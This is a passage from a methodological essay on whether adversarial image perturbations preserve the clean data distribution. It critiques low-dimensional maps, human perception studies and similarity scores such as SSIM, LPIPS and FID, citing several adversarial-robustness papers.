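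Chari and Pachter also fitted UMAP to cell data and then used the fitted map to place points drawn uniformly at random from the high-dimensional space. On the map, the random points resembled the cells in structure. Perturbed images added to a UMAP map of clean images could likewise appear to share the clean images' structure even if they lack it in the high-dimensional space.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures. They accept that the maps do not preserve distances, but argue that measures of neighbourhood and class preservation show that the maps contain useful biological information. The disagreement is partly about what a map is for. If a map replaces all 30 of a cat image's neighbours with 30 other cats, the Jaccard distance is 1, the worst possible value, but neighbour agreement is still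 perfect. Neighbour agreement is the relevant measure for questions about class structure. But Chari and Pachter also tried to predict each cell's type or experimental condition from its neighbours, and this worked consistently less well on the map than in more dimensions. On MNIST, van der Maaten and Hinton found the map slightly better than the pixels, so the amount of class information lost varies with the data.

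*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and lists best practices for making and using such maps. Kobak also co-wrote it, as did Leland McInnes, one of the creators of UMAP, so the review is not independent of the reply or of the methods it covers. Still, neither side of the dispute gives a reason to read the distance between two clusters off a map. A map can suggest what to measure, but the measurement has to be made elsewhere.

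### A procedure for checking a map

The faults above suggest six checks for perturbed images. The checks need a clean reference set, a second clean set that shares no photographs with it, and the perturbed versions of the second set. Both clean sets have to follow the same selection rule. For instance, if only correctly classified images are attacked, the reference set should also contain only correctly classified images.

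1. Compare clean images with clean images. Map the second clean set against the reference set, using exactly the steps planned for the perturbed images. Any separation between the two must come from the procedure or from chance. This catches differences between separate fits, such as the one that may explain the perfect detection rate of Koroma and colleagues, and distortions from adding new points to an existing map. It also shows which classes were already in several pieces before the attack.

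2. Repeat the comparison with random noise in place of the perturbation. For FGSM, adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel value gives noise of the same size in both the max norm and Euclidean length, apart from any clipping. This catches changes that the attack shares with any disturbance of the image.

3. Use several seeds, and several values of the perplexity or number of neighbours, and report all the runs. This catches false clusters, tangles and cluster positions that depend on where the points started. More seeds cannot reveal exaggerated separation, because the added constant cancels in every run.

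4. Colour the same map by original label and then by predicted label. This catches the mistake of treating a change of labels as a movement of points.

5. Make another map from the features of a network that the attacker did not use, preferably one trained on different images. This catches the circular evidence that comes from the attacked network's own last layers. The second network's accuracy on the perturbed images belongs beside the map, in case the attack fooled that network as well.

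6. Calculate scores in the space from which the map was made, for the perturbed images and for both controls. The silhouette score catches exaggerated gaps, such as the one in the example with the added constant. Neighbour agreement with the clean reference images catches class shifts that the map has invented or concealed. The distance from each perturbed image to its nearest reference image catches outliers that the map has pulled in, if it is clearly larger than for the second clean set. Counting how many other images have a given image among their nearest neighbours exposes hubs. A two-sample test can then check for a change in the marginal distribution. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software for seeing where a map has distorted distances, which can help to locate the source of a disagreement. Where the map and the scores conflict,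 the scores are the better evidence, because they do not depend on fitting the data onto a page.

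## What looking at the images can establish

Papers on adversarial attacks often print a few clean photographs next to their perturbed versions. Readers can judge from such a pair whether the object still belongs to the same class and whether the picture has visibly changed. These judgements don't test whether the perturbed set follows the clean distribution, because people shown a photograph of a cat still see a cat after almost any faint change to the pixels.

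In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) compared human recognition with a detector on CIFAR-10 images. The attack moved each image a set Euclidean distance while keeping the network's prediction correct. At distances of 1 and 2.5, five people named the class correctly 88% of the time, compared with 85% for clean images. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in the attacked network's features flagged every perturbed image at a 5% false-alarm rate. The total variation between the clean and perturbed marginals was therefore at least about 0.95 in that feature space, and hence in pixel space. The human figures come from only 16 or 17 judgements at each distance, and with another type of network the detector caught at most half of the images. Even so, people can recognise images as well as before when the marginal distribution has changed almost completely.

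### Small in each pixel, large in total

The Euclidean length of a perturbation doesn't alone determine whether people notice it. The common CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 per pixel value allows a change with a length of up to √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives nearly the same length, √3, or about 1.73. The white pixel is easy to see on a dark background, while the change spread over the whole image is hard to see.

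The same bound allows a longer perturbation in a larger image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the length can reach 12.2. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs of this size had been perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions each (clean, and with bounds of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they identified most perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

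A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because someone who called every image perturbed would score 100%. That cannot explain this result, since the same people rarely called the images at 1/255 perturbed. However, they had seen examples beforehand and saw each photograph in all five versions, which probably made the task easier. A change of 8/255 is therefore not imperceptible in general, contrary to the usual claim, though it may be in a thumbnail seen once.

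### From a few panels to a whole set

If a paper prints eight randomly chosen perturbed images, all eight will look fine about 5% of the time even when 31% of the whole set looks wrong. Authors also rarely say they chose their examples at random. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that two recolouring attacks distorted their images more than the examples in the original papers suggested. They say those examples may have been selected strategically, but also that their own target network was unusually robust and may have required larger changes.

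To judge whether perturbed images pass as members of the clean set, people need to see them without their originals. A side-by-side comparison instead tests whether people notice the change. For example, a repainted wall is obvious beside the original photograph but may look natural alone.

Fazlija and colleagues used this unpaired design to test six "unrestricted" attacks, which recolour or regenerate parts of an image without a limit on pixel changes. The 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 modified ImageNet pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Viewing time was not fixed, and sessions took about 18 to 24 minutes on average. Images from AdvPP, the attack people found most convincing, had a mean rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment.

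The researchers then ran an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the mean ratings differ by more than 0.2, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close. None of the six attacks passed. Passing would have shown only that the average ratings were similar, which can be true of two very different distributions. The results are also weak evidence about perturbations limited to 8/255, which change images in a different way.

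### Brief glimpses and forced choices

When people have unlimited time, they mostly see the original object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore showed each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns. Their 38 participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible on a screen. The attack targeted ten networks at once, after blurring their inputs to imitate the human retina.

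Any disturbance can make an image harder to recognise, so the control images used the same perturbation flipped upside down. This keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. The flipped version changed the predictions of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while attacks with the upright version succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the upright version. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

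In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" within a slightly larger bound of 40. In all three groups, people chose the attack's target more often than the 50% expected by chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image.

Elsayed and colleagues say that people without a time limit generally still see the original class. They support this mainly by inviting readers to look at the printed examples, which are weak evidence about a whole set of images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later ran the cat-or-dog task without a time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). People chose the wrong animal in 13.5% of trials with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with a control. They therefore usually still saw the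 original class, but the researchers accept that large perturbations may work partly by hiding details that distinguish the animals.

Their paper also reports a brief-viewing experiment in which errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. The experiment had the same number of participants in each group as the 2018 study, and the two papers share several authors. The data are probably the same, so the experiment shouldn't count as a replication.

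In their three main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller bounds, from 2 to 16 out of 255, and left the images on screen until people answered. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, with 396 people, the photograph showed something other than a cat. One version was perturbed towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. In the other two experiments, with 389 people each, the second version was perturbed away from the class or towards a third class. People chose the version the networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the preference grew with the bound.

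This is good evidence that people can perceive something related to the target class in the perturbations. It fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues in which attacks add predictive features to an image. But a slight preference between two pictures of an omelette doesn't mean that anyone sees a cat, so the original label still applies. The preference also doesn't show that such pictures occur in the clean distribution.

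Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labeled images, apparently at their own pace. Several of their experiments used "fooling images", synthetic patterns that a network classifies as familiar objects. In one, 200 people chose the machine's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. Fooling images have no clean originals, so this result is not evidence about whether a perturbation preserves a distribution.

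Another of their experiments did use perturbed images, 100 MNIST digits in which the attack had altered up to 14% of the pixels. Each of 200 people guessed which digit the machine had classified each image as, and 89% of them did better than chance. Participants could not choose the original digit, which left nine options, so someone who was right only 20% of the time would have counted toward the 89%. Because the original digit was excluded, the experiment also cannot show how many people would still have named it.

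A critical reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calls the agreement between people and networks weak and highly variable. It attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by the limited choice of answers. In five new experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. This objection applies less to the paired choices of Veerabadran and colleagues, because both pictures come from the same photograph.

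### When people see a different class

Deciding which label a perturbed image should carry requires human judgement. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people and GPT-4 classified 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a highly robust network had misclassified under attack. The researchers judged 727 of the images (28%) invalid, because the labelled object had become unrecognisable or the attack had introduced an object from another class. A random sample of four of these images would contain no invalid ones 27% of the time.

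The 28% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary networks. A robust network resists faint noise, so the attacks that fool it may be those that visibly change the image's content. But when an attack adds a new object, a network that correctly identifies that object is still scored as wrong under the original label.

Small perturbations can also cause the opposite failure, where the class people see changes but the model's output doesn't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such perturbations in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, within bounds where some of the models provably could not change their answer. They also showed that defences against ordinary attacks make this failure worse.

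Adding a bar of 20 white pixels to a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7, a change with a Euclidean length of √20, or about 4.5. A model whose answer is constant within a distance of 5 must still classify the image as a 1. The more perturbations leave a model's answer unchanged, the more likely it is that one of them would change a person's answer.

If an attack did this to every 1 in a data set and the digits kept their labels, the model's accuracy would stay the same even though the class's distribution had changed. So unchanged accuracy doesn't show that an attack preserved the joint distribution.

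Borji takes this failure to an extreme with large perturbations. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the five participants recognised.

| Euclidean length | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation that keeps the network's label | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| Random noise of the same length | 85% | 73% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

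The network classified every image in the first row correctly, even when people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two rows, but the fall from 88% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, which is in the range where recognition had barely declined.

People can also disagree about an image's class. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digit images designed to divide opinion and asked people which number each one showed. Excluding the 154 of 400 participants who failed attention checks left 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, or about six per image. For images like these, a majority vote discards information, and estimating the joint distribution requires the share of people who choose each label. The images were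 not bounded perturbations of clean digits, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary attacks create such ambiguity.

### Similarity scores for single images

Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a human study at about £215 per attack. Many papers instead calculate how similar each perturbed image is to its original. The simplest scores are pixel norms, such as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is a rescaled version of that length. *SPAT* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that these scores treat pixels as independent and don't always match human judgement of blurring or spatial changes. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values without changing how it looks.

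The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one pair of windows x and y,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance between the windows. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0-to-1 scale, prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical windows score 1.

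Suppose an attack adds or subtracts 8/255 at random to each pixel. In a patch of smooth sky, where brightness has a standard deviation of 0.02, SSIM falls to about 0.63. In a patch of fur with a standard deviation of 0.2, it stays at about 0.99. The pixel norm is the same in both patches, but people notice noise more easily in the sky, so SSIM is closer than the norm to what they see.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements. It can handle changes for which pixel norms are misleading, and Swain and colleagues use it to measure perceptual distance. But LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial attacks are designed to disturb. A perturbation that transfers to the LPIPS network could produce a large distance even if no person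 would notice a difference between the images.

Fazlija and colleagues checked 15 scores of this general type, all of which compare an image with its original, against their human ratings. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent, but its rank correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the six attacks. The weak correlation may be partly due to the task, since people rated how real an image looked without seeing its original.

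A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the class is unchanged. Adding the bar that turns a 1 into a 7 leaves most of the windows that SSIM averages over untouched, so the score can stay high. Swain and colleagues report that their own attack, which alters an autoencoder's code instead of pixels, produced images that were perceptually similar to the originals but often looked like members of another class.

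### Scores for whole sets

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two sets instead of two images. It passes both sets through the Inception network and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set's features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID is closer to the question about distributions, but it ignores everything except means and covariances. Suppose one feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in clean images, but takes only the values −1 and +1, equally often, in perturbed ones. The means and variances match, so FID is 0, even though the total variation distance is 1. FID also ignores labels, so it would again be 0 if two equally common classes were swapped, as in the Gaussian example.

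Fazlija and colleagues calculated the same distance with features from DINOv2, a more recent image model. They also calculated a kernel distance, which is a form of MMD. Lower values mean the modified set is closer to the real one. The table lists the attacks from most to least convincing to people, with the approximate number of successful images for each.

| Attack | Mean human rating | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Images |
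|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 240 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 420 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | 0.235 | 1,270 |
| DA | −1.39 | 696 | 0.408 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | 0.074 | 910 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 147 | 0.067 | 2,730 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings. Fazlija and colleagues take the mismatch between such scores and the ratings as a reason not to rely on automated metrics alone. But the distance falls almost steadily as the number of images rises, and estimates from small sets tend to be too high because chance errors in the covariances add to the distance. The NCF set also contains versions of nearly all 2,966 real images, so its subjects match the real set closely, while the AdvPP set contains versions of only about 8% of them. Much of the reversed ranking may therefore come from the number and choice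 of images.

The usual estimate of kernel distance doesn't have this bias towards higher values in small sets, and it gives the best scores to the two attacks that people found most convincing. It still ranks NCF and cAdv ahead of ACA and DA, contrary to the human ratings. NCF and cAdv recolour images but mostly preserve shapes. People easily notice a red lizard, but DINOv2's features may depend more on its shape than on its colour.
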